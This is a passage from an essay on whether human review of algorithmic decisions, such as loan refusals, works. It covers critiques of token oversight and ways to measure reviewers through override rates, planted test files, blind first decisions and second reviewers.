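*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the best-known case against relying on reviewers. It surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government software and concludes that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies do harm by creating a "false sense of security". An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend because a human will supposedly catch the errors, and when the human doesn't,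 the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Green proposes that, before the public approves the software, agencies should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that any proposed oversight works.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposes something similar on a smaller scale: organisations should test human oversight and not rely on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. This seems right, but it leaves open what to do with the software when reviewers fail the test. A lender should stop using the software if it is poor, but if it is good, the lender may serve applicants better by being open about automation and spending the money for reviewers on corrections for people who bring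 new facts.

Token review can also leave people with fewer rights than full automation would. In Europe, a loan applicant refused by software alone can demand human intervention and contest the decision. If an officer confirms the refusal without really reviewing it and nobody finds out, the lender will treat the decision as human, and the applicant loses both rights.

People do correct machines under the right conditions, as the recruiters did when they made a skewed shortlist fairer. *Better Together* argues that, besides correcting errors, oversight can serve fairness by making a person responsible for a decision, since software cannot be, and by bringing in empathy. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued a human re-review about as much when error rates were low as when they were high. A person who explains a refusal and listens to the reply may still help the applicant, even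 if the decision stands.

That last argument works only if the officer could have changed the answer, because listening to an appeal with no power to grant it is a performance. So the two views agree on more than they seem to. The case for review depends on reviewers having new information, enough time, authority and nothing to fear, and Green objects that policies require a reviewer without ensuring any of this. Which view fits a given organisation depends on whether its reviewers catch mistakes, which the organisation can find out.

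### Measuring the reviewers

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. Poland's rate of just under 1% was a good reason to investigate. TechDispatch cites another, an outside audit's finding that Spanish police followed VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that reviewers should depart from the software often enough to prove that they can. This makes sense as a warning sign but would be a mistake as a target, because an officer who had to overrule one file in five could do it by guessing and would look the same from the outside as a team that judged each file carefully.

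Planted errors get round this. Airports already use them. A technique called Threat Image Projection inserts a fictional weapon or other threat into the X-ray image of a bag, at unpredictable moments, and tells the screener at once whether they caught it. The lender could slip 200 files with a known mistake into the reviewers' queue over a year, such as a debt that the applicant had demonstrably repaid, along with 200 files in which the refusal was sound. If reviewers overturned 120 of the first group and 20 of the second, the lender would know *c* to within about seven percentage points and *f* to within about four. (Staff would have to pull the planted files out again before any letters were sent.)

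Knowing *c* and *f* also reveals something about the software. If *o* is the override rate on real files, the share of refusals that are wrong is

*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

With 20% of real refusals overturned, *c* at 60% and *f* at 10%, the formula gives 20%, the true figure in the example. It breaks down for the guessing team, whose *c* equals *f*, because their overrides contain no information about the software. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted mistakes resemble real ones. A planted file with an obvious contradiction will make reviewers look better than they are, and for disputes about fairness the lender may have no agreed right answer to plant.

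A lender can also ask officers to record a decision before seeing the software's, as some radiology departments do. It can then see how often they change their decisions afterwards, and whether the changes are improvements. This takes longer than checking the software's decision, but the lender could do it for a sample of cases.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two discerning officers judged every refusal separately and the lender reversed it when either wanted to, they would catch 84% of the mistakes but also reverse 19% of the sound refusals, leaving 5,520 wrong outcomes, more than one officer would leave. If the lender reversed a refusal only when both agreed, they would catch just 36% of the mistakes but reverse only 1% of the sound refusals, leaving 4,080 wrong outcomes. Both results assume that the officers err independently, which two people with the same training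 and file probably don't. A second officer who can see the first one's decision may defer to that colleague instead of to the machine.

The lender can easily log how long an officer spends on each file, and a median of 20 seconds would strongly suggest that officers are not really reviewing them. The lender should also compare overrides across groups of applicants, because the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study chose partly according to their own preferences about gender and nationality, with or without software. SB 947 does not require employers to keep any of these figures. But if an employer has to prove it followed the law, a record of the planted errors its reviewers caught would be better evidence than their signatures.
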